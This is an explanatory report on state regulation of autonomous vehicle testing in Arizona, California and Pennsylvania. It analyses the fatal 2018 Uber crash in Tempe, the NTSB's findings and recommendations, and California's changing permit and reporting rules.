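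The defenders' point about predictability is well supported. Pittsburgh's mayor also said that companies looked for clear rules and for local officials with experience of testing, according to The Regulatory Review's *State Regulation Fosters Autonomous Vehicle Development*. But a state with a single regulator and clear rules can still review a safety plan. The argument for trial and error is weaker, because somebody has to notice the errors. After the crash, the New York Times reported that Uber's cars in Arizona had been falling short of a target of 13 miles per human intervention, while Waymo's averaged about 5,600 miles. The two companies may not have counted interventions the same way, but a gap that large should have prompted questions, and Arizona did not collect the figures.

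### Where the cars and the engineers went

By March 2018, Arizona had more than 600 test vehicles, according to the governor's office, and California had about 365. Waymo had nearly halved its test mileage in California between 2016 and 2017. Coppola and colleagues suggested that companies might be avoiding California's reporting rules, but that seems a poor explanation for Waymo, whose reported disengagement rate was very low and made good publicity. Waymo had a stronger reason to prefer a state that allowed driverless cars, because it planned to open a robotaxi service to the public later in 2018. It chose Chandler for the service, and by September 2024 its passengers had travelled more than 20 million miles around Phoenix, according to Norman.

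Arizona offered good weather and a high-tech workforce as well as favorable rules. Phoenix is dry and sunny almost all year, and about a quarter of Chandler's workforce had high-tech jobs, many of them at Intel. California's ban only partly explains where Waymo tested. California gave Waymo its first driverless permit after the rules changed in 2018, but Waymo had not begun driverless testing under it by November 2019, when the NTSB published its crash report. If the law had been the only obstacle, Waymo would probably have started sooner.

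Arizona won less of the industry than its vehicle count suggests. Waymo kept its headquarters and much of its engineering in California, and Uber ran much of its safety driver training from Pittsburgh. Companies also kept applying for permits in California. Norman counts 13 companies with permission to test or operate in Arizona by 2025, but this can't be compared with California's 62 permit holders in 2019, because Arizona did not require companies using safety drivers to file a statement. Arizona mainly won road testing and, later, a large commercial service, so it was competing for the part of the business that exposed its residents to the most risk.

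### From executive order to statute

In October 2018, seven months after the crash, Ducey created the Institute of Automated Mobility by another executive order. It brought together companies, officials and university researchers to study the technology and recommend policy. The Arizona Commerce Authority, the state's economic development agency, was to oversee it, according to MotorWeek's *Arizona Govenor Signs Off on Automated Mobility Institute* (2018). The institute did not approve or refuse tests. The NTSB found that by November 2019 Arizona still had not changed its testing rules.

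In March 2021, the legislature put much of the 2018 order into law through *HB 2813*, which passed the House 59 to 0 and the Senate 26 to 1. Lawmakers did not adopt the NTSB's recommendation to require companies to submit an application for review.

Under the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2813* (2021), a safety driver must be licensed and able to take over, but a company testing with one still files nothing. A company operating driverless cars must submit a written statement and a plan telling police and other emergency workers how to deal with its cars. The statement covers many of the same points as the 2018 order, including the car's ability to obey traffic law and the company's liability for citations. A robotaxi service otherwise follows the state's rules for ride-hailing companies, except those that make sense only for a human driver. Cities and counties may not add requirements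 or fees, but airports may charge for access and decide where the cars stop.

The statute also limits what the state can do about a car it thinks is unsafe. In March 2018, Ducey had Uber's testing suspended eight days after the crash. Under the 2021 law, the transportation department normally has to take these steps before it can suspend an AV's registration or restrict its use on safety grounds:

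1. It asks the company for information, if it has evidence that the vehicle is probably in unsafe mechanical condition and likely to endanger people.
2. It considers the response and decides whether the vehicle is in fact unsafe.
3. It sends a notice explaining its evidence and giving the company time to certify that it has dealt with the problem.
4. It suspends or restricts the vehicle only if the company fails to certify this or the department finds the certification untrue.

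"Mechanical condition" is an odd test for software, though the law gives an adjustment to the driving system as one example of a correction. Commercial vehicles such as heavy trucks still have separate enforcement rules. The department may also act at once when a driverless operator has not submitted its statement or police plan, which is faster than it can act against a dangerous car.

These terms appear to apply to robotaxi companies in 2026. Stateline counted Arizona among the states that passed AV laws in 2025, but in December 2025 the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona* listed no AV law after 2022. The state still does not require public reports of disengagements or miles driven.

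### Whether California loosened its rules in reply

California did allow driverless testing after Arizona, but it had started work on its AV rules well before Ducey's first order.

| Date | Arizona | California |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | | A law tells the DMV to write AV rules by January 2015 |
| September 2014 | | First testing rules, which require a safety driver |
| August 2015 | First executive order, with no application | |
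| December 2016 | Ducey welcomes Uber's cars | The DMV acts against 16 Uber registrations |
| Late February 2018 | | The state clears rules for driverless testing |
| 1 March 2018 | Second executive order, with a written statement for driverless cars | |
| 2 April 2018 | | First date for driverless permits |
| March 2021 | HB 2813 | |

Losing tests to Arizona may have pushed California to finish its rules for driverless cars. While those rules were pending, Ian Adams was using Waymo's Arizona service to embarrass the state, and when Uber left San Francisco, it had promised to work for new statewide rules. But there is no direct evidence, such as an official naming Arizona as the reason, that the competition changed California's decisions.

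California relaxed its ban on empty test cars but kept its permits and public reports. It also added stricter requirements for driverless tests, including continuous remote monitoring of the vehicle and extensive earlier testing in controlled conditions that resembled the roads where it would drive. Arizona, by contrast, accepted companies' own assurances that their cars were safe.

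## The Tempe crash and what state oversight could have changed

On 18 March 2018, 17 days after Arizona's second executive order, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe. Because the car had a safety driver at the wheel, the order did not require Uber to send the state even a written statement. The NTSB investigated for 20 months, and its report is detailed enough to consider, for each failure, whether stricter state rules would have prevented the crash.

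### How the software lost track of a pedestrian

The car, a modified 2017 Volvo XC90, was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. It was just before 10 pm, the road was dry and the streetlights were on. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue where there was no crosswalk.

According to the NTSB, Uber's software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a "goal" that depended on the kind of object. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of continuing along that lane. An object the software couldn't identify had no goal, so the software treated it as standing still. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal either, but the software could still predict a path if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's past positions.

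The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and it reclassified her again and again.

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Standing still or along the next lane |
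| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

With 1.5 seconds left before impact, the software planned to steer right to avoid the object. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it was too late for that, and only hard braking could have helped.

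Uber had limited the software's braking to 0.71 g, or 71% of the acceleration due to gravity, although police tests showed that the car could manage about 0.92 g on that road. It had also limited how quickly the braking could build up. If avoiding a collision would take more than these limits allowed, the software held off braking for one second. Uber called this "action suppression" and used it to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the safety driver time to take over, but the car did not alert the driver that the pause had begun.

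After the pause, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent a collision. If it couldn't, the car sounded an alarm and began to slow gradually, rather than braking hard to lessen the impact. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. The driver took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, at 39 mph, and braked only afterward. The car had already lost a little speed, mostly because it was slowing for a planned right turn.

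Removing the one-second pause would not have prevented the collision. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, a car that began braking 1.2 seconds before impact, but stayed within Uber's braking limits, would still have hit Herzberg at about 30 to 35 mph. Those limits and the late recognition of the danger contributed more to the crash than the pause did.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber had the system switch off whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. With the factory system on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed that the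 sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, in the United Kingdom, restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. Uber had good technical reasons for switching the system off, but by December 2018 it had resolved both problems by changing its radar frequency and agreeing with Volvo which system should take priority.

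### One safety driver and a phone

This left the safety driver as the main protection against a crash, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. In-car video showed her looking down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. A lap before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but it had recorded no input from her. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

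The driver broke a clear rule, but this kind of lapse was predictable. People who supervise a machine that usually works tend to stop paying attention, a problem known as automation complacency, and they get worse at catching failures as failures become rarer. This driver had completed the route in autonomous mode 73 times, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times.

Uber also knew that safety drivers were breaking its ban on phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them, retraining nine and dismissing nine. A camera in each car faced the driver, but supervisors seldom checked the footage, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Uber had 16 supervisors for 254 safety drivers in Tempe. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's footage before the crash.

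Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, and the other sat in the passenger seat and logged events on a laptop. In September and October, Uber gave both jobs to the driver, after fitting a tablet that made logging simpler. Uber said the change let it put more cars on the road. It also meant the driver sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and nobody was in the passenger seat to notice if the driver used a phone.

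Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no background in safety. Uber trained safety drivers to watch for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and drivers said they routinely encountered jaywalkers. But the software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

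### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB named one probable cause and then the contributing factors, in this order:

1. The safety driver failed to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip.
2. Uber assessed safety risks inadequately, oversaw its drivers ineffectively and lacked adequate measures against automation complacency, all because of its inadequate safety culture.
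3. Herzberg, who was impaired, crossed the road outside a crosswalk.
4. The Arizona Department of Transportation's oversight of AV testing was insufficient.

In its detailed findings, though not in this statement, the board said that the cut from two people to one had removed a safeguard and made Uber's poor oversight more dangerous. Herzberg's blood contained enough methamphetamine to strongly suggest impairment. The investigators couldn't tell whether she had failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to stop. In a separate statement, the board's vice-chairman, Bruce Landsberg, also pointed to her responsibility for her own safety, but called the crash "predictable and avoidable".

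The NTSB does not decide legal blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in suits for damages. In November 2019, prosecutors were reportedly still considering criminal charges against the driver (IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*). Uber had reportedly settled a lawsuit with Herzberg's family by then (FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*).

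Arizona comes last on the list, but the state knew little about the safety of AV testing on its roads. IEEE Spectrum found in the NTSB's documents that Arizona's oversight committee, transportation department and Department of Public Safety had not collected any information from AV companies to monitor their safety. The documents also record that the committee met twice, once more than 12 News had reported. A committee representative told investigators that many other states' laws "stifled innovation and did not substantially increase safety". The claim about safety deserves consideration, because at least two other states had a chance to catch Uber's failures.

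### What California's rules would have caught

By March 2018, Uber held a California permit and was testing in San Francisco as well as Arizona. Its other 2017 Volvo XC90s used the same software as the car in Tempe, so California's permit had not made Uber fix that software. The NTSB describes the change from two people in each car to one as a company-wide decision and mentions no exception for San Francisco, though it doesn't say how many people sat in the cars there.

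In 2019, the NTSB summarised California's main requirements for tests with a safety driver, which can be compared with what went wrong in Tempe.

California required specialised training for safety drivers. Uber already had a course of at least three weeks with written and driving tests, and the driver in Tempe had passed it. The NTSB ruled out her experience and knowledge of the system as factors in the crash.

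California required the safety driver to be in physical control of the car or actively monitoring it. Uber's procedures also required active monitoring, and Arizona law already prohibited watching video while driving. Another rule against looking away would probably have changed little unless someone checked that drivers obeyed it.

A developer had to test in controlled conditions first. Those tests might have exposed the software's trouble with jaywalkers, but only if they included a jaywalker and the state asked to see the results.

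Uber recorded 37 crashes and other incidents involving cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, usually from behind. Two were acts of vandalism. In one of the remaining two, the test car hit a bent bollard, and in the other, a safety driver swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. A regulator reading reports of these incidents would have had little reason to suspect that drivers were watching their phones.

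Disengagement reports would have shown regulators how often people had to take over from Uber's software, which was reportedly far more often than with Waymo's. That could have led a regulator to question Uber more closely. But the reports came only once a year, and the NTSB noted that a company could improve its count by making its system slower to disengage. The reports also didn't measure how well Uber supervised its drivers.

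California also banned paid rides in test cars, but this was irrelevant to the crash because Uber had stopped carrying passengers in November 2017. The requirements in the NTSB's summary did not include emergency braking, a second person in the car or a check on the driver's attention.

California's power to review an application was potentially more useful than any single rule. Officials could ask for clarification or more documents before issuing a permit, so they could have asked what had replaced Volvo's emergency braking, or who watched the footage of the drivers. But Uber's answers might have looked quite good on paper, because it had cameras in its cars, a ban on phones, and policies for random checks and drug testing. In practice, it rarely checked the footage, and it tested for drugs sporadically. The driver in Tempe had never taken a drug test for Uber, even after the crash. A state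 that only read the company's documents would probably have missed these lapses.

An initial state review would also have gone out of date. Uber removed the second person after its tests had begun, so an application approved in early 2017 would have described a two-person crew that no longer existed by the end of the year. The state would have needed to hear about changes like this, and preferably approve them.

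The process the NTSB recommended to Arizona addressed the problem more directly than California's rules did. A developer would have to submit a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive drivers, with specific countermeasures, and a group of experts would evaluate it before the state issued a permit. Uber had no safety plan, so it would have had to write one and explain how a driver working alone could stay alert. This would probably have made the crash less likely, but how much less would have depended on how good the experts were and whether anyone inspected Uber's operation afterwards.

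In March 2015, SAE International published guidelines for testing prototypes on public roads. They covered the choice of test routes and the training and oversight of safety drivers, but they were voluntary and failed to fill the gap.

### Pennsylvania before and after the crash

Uber's self-driving division was based in Pittsburgh and was testing there when the crash happened. Pennsylvania had set up a task force on AV policy in June 2016, but the state still had no guidance for companies that wanted to test. In practice, it probably gave Uber about as much freedom as Arizona did.

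The NTSB doesn't specifically say whether Uber also used only one safety driver per car in Pittsburgh, but it describes the change as company-wide, which suggests that Uber did. The software was the same in both cities, so if the Pittsburgh cars also carried only one person, much the same crash could have happened there. This weakens the argument that Arizona's bid for test fleets caused Uber's poor practices. It doesn't absolve Arizona. The governor had publicly welcomed Uber's test cars, the company kept 40 of them in Tempe, and state agencies had not asked how it ran them.

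Pennsylvania issued its guidance in July 2018. Members of its task force told the NTSB that the crash and how Uber tested had significantly influenced the guidance. To get a permit, a developer had to acknowledge that it met 12 safety criteria covering data recording, the training and testing of safety drivers, and the operation of the driving system. It also had to submit a risk plan that covered inattention and the safety measures for when the driving system disengaged.

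A developer could send the state the voluntary self-assessment it had written for NHTSA instead of a risk plan, which was a fairly large loophole. Two developers did so, even though those assessments varied in quality.

If Pennsylvania's guidance had been binding in Arizona in 2018, it would have addressed some of Uber's failures. Uber would have had to explain how it dealt with inattentive drivers. Because it was testing at up to 45 mph, above the guidance's 25 mph threshold, it would also have needed either a second person in the front of the car or enhanced training for a single driver. But Uber could have chosen the training, and its course already included emergency scenarios on a closed track. The conditions that the NTSB lists also did not require developers to leave a car's factory-fitted emergency braking on.

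All six developers testing in the state obtained the voluntary permit, and by November 2019 they all had two people in each test car, although the guidance would have let some of them use only one. But a developer that cared less about its reputation could have tested without a permit.

Uber stopped testing on public roads everywhere the day after the crash, a week before Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state. The company closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. On 20 December it resumed testing in Pittsburgh, now with a Pennsylvania permit and very different practices.

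| | Tempe, March 2018 | Pittsburgh, from December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Top speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |
| Test area | Five routes in the Tempe area | A one-mile loop |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Off in autonomous mode | On |
| When the software could not avoid a collision | One-second pause, then an alarm and gradual slowing | Emergency braking to reduce the impact, with no pause |
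| Pedestrians away from a crosswalk | No goal assigned | Software can assign the goal of crossing |
| Monitoring of the driver | Camera footage that supervisors rarely checked | A chime in the car and a report to the supervisor after several seconds looking away |
| Limit on driving time | 10 hours | 4 hours per shift |
| Responsibility for safety | Head of operations | A separate safety department |

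Uber also reran the Tempe crash in a simulation with its September 2018 software. The software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time to avoid her. Uber was testing its own product on a scenario it knew well, so the result shows only that it had fixed this particular fault.

The changes seem to owe more to the death and the scrutiny that followed than to Pennsylvania's guidance. The guidance didn't require a second person at 25 mph, but Uber used one anyway. The company had also commissioned an outside review and met NTSB investigators, who told it about the problems they were finding. The guidance may still have been useful as a check on any company tempted to return to the old practices once the attention faded.

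Pennsylvania has since loosened one important rule. In 2019 its vehicle code still required a driver inside the car, but the state now allows driverless operation.

### What became of the recommendations

The NTSB made six recommendations, which it had no power to enforce. It sent them out that December and asked for replies within 90 days (NTSB, 2019). The table combines the status of open recommendations from the NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, a page updated in April 2026, with closing dates from its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

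| Number | Recipient | Recommendation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Require a safety self-assessment from every company testing on public roads | Open, unacceptable response |
| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Evaluate the assessments and check that they include appropriate safeguards | Open, unacceptable response |
| H-19-49 | Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive drivers | Open, awaiting response |
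| H-19-50 | Arizona | Have experts evaluate each application before the state issues a permit | Open, awaiting response |
| H-19-51 | American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt the process recommended to Arizona | Closed in December 2020 |
| H-19-52 | Uber | Finish setting up a formal safety management system | Closed in April 2024 |

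NHTSA (2020) declined to make the assessments mandatory, saying that developers did not agree on how to evaluate such information for safety and that voluntary disclosure was the "best and quickest way" to make progress. NHTSA had reason to say this about the software, because there was no standard test for how well a car recognises pedestrians. But the NTSB had also asked NHTSA to check for safeguards such as monitoring of the safety driver, and an official can find out whether a company reviews its camera footage without evaluating its software.

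NHTSA asked the board to classify its reply as acceptable, but the board did not. Jennifer Homendy, a board member, had already accused the agency of putting "technology advancement here before saving lives", according to AZPM's *Safety agency says distracted driver caused fatal Uber autonomous test vehicle crash*. The NTSB (2023) repeated the criticism in a letter to federal truck regulators, writing that NHTSA was failing to provide the safeguards needed for testing on public roads. In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a national programme to evaluate and oversee AVs, but that was voluntary too (*ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*, 2025).

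More than six years after its letter, the NTSB still listed its two recommendations to Arizona as awaiting a response. The state had since passed an AV law, but without the application process. It also continued to treat its rules as an attraction. ADOT (2025), a presentation by Arizona's transportation department, listed "Regulatory Environment" among the state's advantages for AVs, along with its climate, infrastructure and proving grounds.

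The closed recommendations achieved less than their status might suggest. The motor vehicle administrators' association only had to inform and encourage the states, so the NTSB could rate its action acceptable whether or not any state changed its rules. In April 2026, the NTSB said many states still had no requirements for managing the risks of AV tests. Another developer had acquired Uber's self-driving division.

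## California's permits and public reports

California officials already reviewed a company's application before it could test, which was part of what the NTSB wanted from Arizona. The state also required public reports, which for years were outsiders' main source of figures on how well driverless cars were working. In April 2026 it dropped the best known figure, the count of disengagements. Developers disliked the count, and a prominent safety engineer thought it could make testing more dangerous.

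### From one permit to three

The 2012 law, SB 1298, let companies test AVs on public roads with a driver and left the details to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Under the DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), nobody may run a vehicle in autonomous mode on a public road except as the law and the DMV's rules allow.

The 2014 rules created a permit for testing with a safety driver. The 2018 rules added one permit for driverless testing and another for deployment, which covers selling or leasing AVs to the public and charging for rides or deliveries. The table shows their main conditions after 2018. It draws on the NTSB's summary, the California State Assembly's briefing paper for a hearing, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), and the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which prints the old deployment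 rules alongside the new ones.

| Permit | Main conditions under the 2018 rules |
|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Earlier tests in controlled conditions; trained drivers with three years' experience, at most one point on their licence, no drink-driving offence in ten years and no blame for a crash that killed or seriously injured someone |
| Driverless testing | Earlier tests in conditions like those on the intended roads; a communication link to a remote operator; a plan telling police how to deal with the car; written notice to local authorities of where and when it would drive |
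| Deployment | Certification that the car could obey traffic law and met industry standards on cyber-attacks; a recorder that kept the 30 seconds before a crash; a summary of the company's testing |

Running a robotaxi service also requires permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates commercial passenger services. This second approval gave cities a way to object. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority asked the commission to reject Waymo's request to operate commercially throughout the city, citing emergency calls about AVs that had blocked traffic or driven erratically.

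The DMV mostly checked documents and did not require a driving test of the kind that human applicants have to pass. For a deployment permit, the company itself had to certify that it "is satisfied, based on the results of the tests and validations", that its vehicles were safe. It also had to submit a summary of its testing, which the DMV could compare with the certification. The summary included the miles driven, the methods used, and the cause of every crash that had injured someone or done more than $1,000 of damage to one person's property. Officials could read the summary and ask for more, which was impossible in Arizona.

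### Crash reports and disengagement reports

Companies with a testing permit had to report crashes. They also had to file annual reports that gave the cause of each disengagement and the miles driven in autonomous mode.

The definition of a disengagement left room for judgement, because someone had to decide afterwards whether safety had required the driver to step in. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), which explains the new rules, describes the old requirement more broadly than the definition did, as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. Two companies could therefore have filed quite different numbers after identical drives.

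Readers compared the companies anyway. In the reports filed in January 2018, Waymo listed 63 disengagements, or one every 5,596 miles, according to Automotive Testing Technology International. R Street Institute's *Slowing down driverless cars would be a fatal mistake* called such comparisons "apples-to-oranges" because companies used different definitions and strategies and drove in different conditions.

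### How a careful company could look worse

The most serious criticism came from Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Koopman and Osyk argued that the safety of a road test depends on how the system is likely to fail and how well the human supervisor copes with those failures, two factors that a count of disengagements mixes together.

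Suppose two companies each test the same software for 10,000 miles on the same streets. Each meets 100 situations that might give a watchful safety driver doubts. In 10 of these, the car will hit something if nobody acts. The cautious company tells its drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt, so they take over 100 times and have no crashes. The reckless company tells its drivers to wait until a crash looks certain, so they take over only in the 10 dangerous situations, and in one of them they act too late to prevent a crash.

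| | Cautious company | Reckless company | Reckless company after 10,000 easy miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Disengagements | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Disengagements per 1,000 miles | 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Crashes | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Ranking the companies by disengagements favors the one that crashed. In the last column, the reckless company has added 10,000 miles around an empty block at four in the morning, which halves its disengagement rate without improving its cars or drivers. Easy miles lower the crash rate too, so crash reports share this weakness, but they rank the companies in the first two columns correctly.

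Koopman (2020), in *We should be worried about road testing safety metrics, not disengagements*, gave other ways the count could mislead. A company's disengagement rate will probably rise if it starts testing in rain or trains its drivers to step in sooner. Another company might report a takeover only if a later simulation showed that the car would have hit something. Leaving out a takeover is reasonable if the car would have missed a pedestrian by 20 feet, but much less so if it would have missed by an inch.

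Koopman didn't accuse companies of doing any of this on purpose. He thought that in a very competitive industry, where the next funding round might depend on the number, people would be tempted to let borderline cases go. He wanted California to stop requiring the reports and instead ask for measures of how safely companies ran their tests.

### What outsiders learned

The best defence of the disengagement reports is that outsiders had little other evidence of the industry's progress. Koopman conceded that it was hard to blame people for using the only measure available from such a secretive industry.

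The mileage figures were useful even without the disengagement counts. For example, they showed that Waymo cut its testing in California in 2017, whereas nobody could look up the matching figure for Arizona. Researchers also used the recorded causes of disengagements. The US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) analysed the disengagements as a first step towards identifying the kinds of crash the technology was prone to.

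Crash reports had fewer critics. Fenwick, a technology law firm, opposed much of the reporting, but its article *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* accepted that collision data were useful. A study cited by the California State Assembly found that rear-end collisions made up 58% of the AV crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022. In California, the driver behind almost always gets the blame. But an AV can provoke such a crash by braking hard for no good reason, and the disengagement count excludes this braking because the system never switches off.

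A single crash report could also prompt the DMV to act. In October 2021, a test car from the developer Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign. Tiny rounding errors had apparently caused a diagnostic check to signal that the car had lost track of its location. The driving system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. The DMV quickly took away the company's permit, and Pony.ai corrected the code. The annual disengagement report would not have reached officials until around the new year.

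### Fleets that outgrew the reporting rules

The 2018 rules required companies to send the DMV crash and disengagement reports only for vehicles under a testing permit. Once a company moved its cars to a deployment permit, it no longer had to file either report, although it would normally be driving more miles and carrying the public.

This became a large gap. According to the California State Assembly, all the companies with testing permits together drove a little over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. Waymo drove 32.3 million miles with passengers in California between the start of 2023 and September 2025, or nearly 12 million a year.

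The gap mattered less for crashes, because NHTSA had required crash reports since 2021 and companies kept sending them to the DMV anyway. But the DMV had no regular source of information about cars that stopped in traffic and could not continue, and learned about them from social media and the news. A 2024 bill, AB 3061, would have made companies report crashes and disengagements whether they were testing or deploying, but the state did not extend its reporting requirements to deployed fleets until the DMV rewrote its rules in 2026.

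### What replaced the disengagement count

The DMV adopted the new rules on 28 April 2026, about 20 months after its first draft. It dropped disengagement reports because it believed they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Developers had made the same argument in their comments and collectively opposed any expansion of the reports.

| New report | What triggers it | Permits covered |
|---|---|---|
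| System failure | A safety driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably | Testing with a safety driver |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person, on the spot or remote, has to drive it away | Driverless testing and deployment |
| Hard braking | The car loses at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), braking at more than 5 m/s² (about half the acceleration due to gravity) for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Both kinds of testing |
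| Miles travelled | Driving in autonomous mode | All |
| Crash | The federal reporting criteria | All |

Companies had 120 days to start filing the new reports, except crash reports. They now report system failures and test mileage monthly. If NHTSA withdraws its order on crash reporting, California will keep the order's June 2025 requirements in force.

The new system no longer penalizes caution, because the cautious company in the example above would not have to report a takeover that was merely precautionary. But the company still decides what counts as a malfunction, which leaves a large loophole. Uber's software in Tempe failed to predict that a jaywalker would cross the road because Uber had not designed it to. If the safety driver had braked in time, Uber could have argued that nothing had malfunctioned and reported nothing. Under the old rule, Uber would have found it harder to justify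 leaving out that takeover.

The braking threshold also leaves out streets with speed limits below 35 mph, where pedestrians are common. The California DMV reasoned that unexpected braking is more likely to cause a crash on faster roads, and worried that reports of harmless braking would mislead the public.

### Safety cases and minimum mileage

Companies now need a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use. It must cover, among other things, cybersecurity, the risks of machine learning, and hazards that arise when nothing has broken. The law firm Covington expects the DMV to examine the substance of these documents, with help from outside experts if necessary. The safety case requirement goes well beyond NHTSA's voluntary self-assessments, which nobody has to approve.

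The DMV softened the requirement after developers objected. A company submits a description of its safety case and supporting evidence, but doesn't have to hand over all the evidence. The DMV also dropped a proposal to require a revised version within 10 business days of any material change, although it can still ask for one. Such an update would have been valuable when Uber went from two people per car to one partway through its test programme.

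More importantly, the duty applies only to driverless testing and deployment, so a company testing with a safety driver, as Uber was in Tempe, does not have to submit a safety case. Koopman and Osyk had outlined a safety case for that kind of testing, centred on the human supervisor. The new reports also don't measure how well safety drivers pay attention.

According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a developer of light vehicles must also complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and then another 50,000 without one before it can apply for commercial deployment. Low-speed vehicles need fewer miles. These minimums prevent a newcomer from skipping a stage, but meeting them is only weak evidence of safety. Waymo's California fleet drove about 60,000 miles on an average day between the start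 of 2023 and September 2025, more than either stage requires.

### Police notices and emergency calls

The rules also carry out AB 1777, a 2024 law passed after San Francisco's public safety officials raised concerns about AVs. Among other things, the law lets a police officer who sees an AV break a traffic law issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company, since there is no driver to ticket. This power starts in July 2026 according to Covington, but in January according to the Assembly's briefing.

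These notices carry no set penalty, although ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light* (2026) presented them as citations. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or 24 hours if the officer thinks the car endangered people. The police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the state relies on the company to pass on complaints about itself. It is unclear what the DMV will do with these complaints, but the new rules do let it restrict a company's fleet without suspending its permit.

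AB 1777 is stricter about emergencies. It requires companies to answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds and, when officials close off an area, to direct their cars out of it within two minutes. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. City dispatchers called the company 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold.

### Whether reporting changed companies or drove them away

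There is little evidence that the reports made companies test more safely. Uber held a California permit while running its careless programme in Tempe. Pony.ai fixed its software after a crash and the loss of its permit, so the report mattered mainly because the DMV was prepared to act on it. There is also little evidence that disengagement counts made testing more dangerous. Koopman's argument about incentives is convincing, but his examples were hypothetical. Reporting seems mainly to have informed outsiders, including the researchers and officials who later worked out what to ask for instead.

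Fenwick argued that the reporting was pushing innovation out of California, and the number of permits has fallen. The California State Assembly counted 36 companies with a permit to test with a safety driver in June 2026, down from a high of 58. The NTSB gave an even higher figure of 62 for January 2019, perhaps because it included lapsed permits.

The timing doesn't fit Fenwick's explanation very well. Companies were already filing disengagement reports in January 2018, a year before the NTSB's count, so the requirement had not stopped dozens of them from applying. Testing also grew as the number of companies shrank. Waymo's figures from January 2018 imply about 350,000 miles in a year, the most of any company then reporting. By 2025, all companies together drove more than 9 million miles a year, nearly half of them driverless.

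The drop in permits looks more like consolidation around a few large developers than an exodus caused by reporting requirements. General Motors stopped funding Cruise, which had lost its driverless permits after a serious crash. Another developer bought Uber's self-driving division. Pony.ai got its permit back, lost it again over problems with its safety drivers, regained it, and then moved its operations to China. Strict enforcement, as distinct from the burden of filing reports, may have contributed to the departures of Cruise and Pony.ai. These cases explain only a few of the lost permits, and some small developers may well have found California too much trouble.

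One California rule clearly sent testing elsewhere. Until April 2026, the state banned AVs weighing more than 10,000 pounds, so companies developing driverless trucks had to test them in other states.

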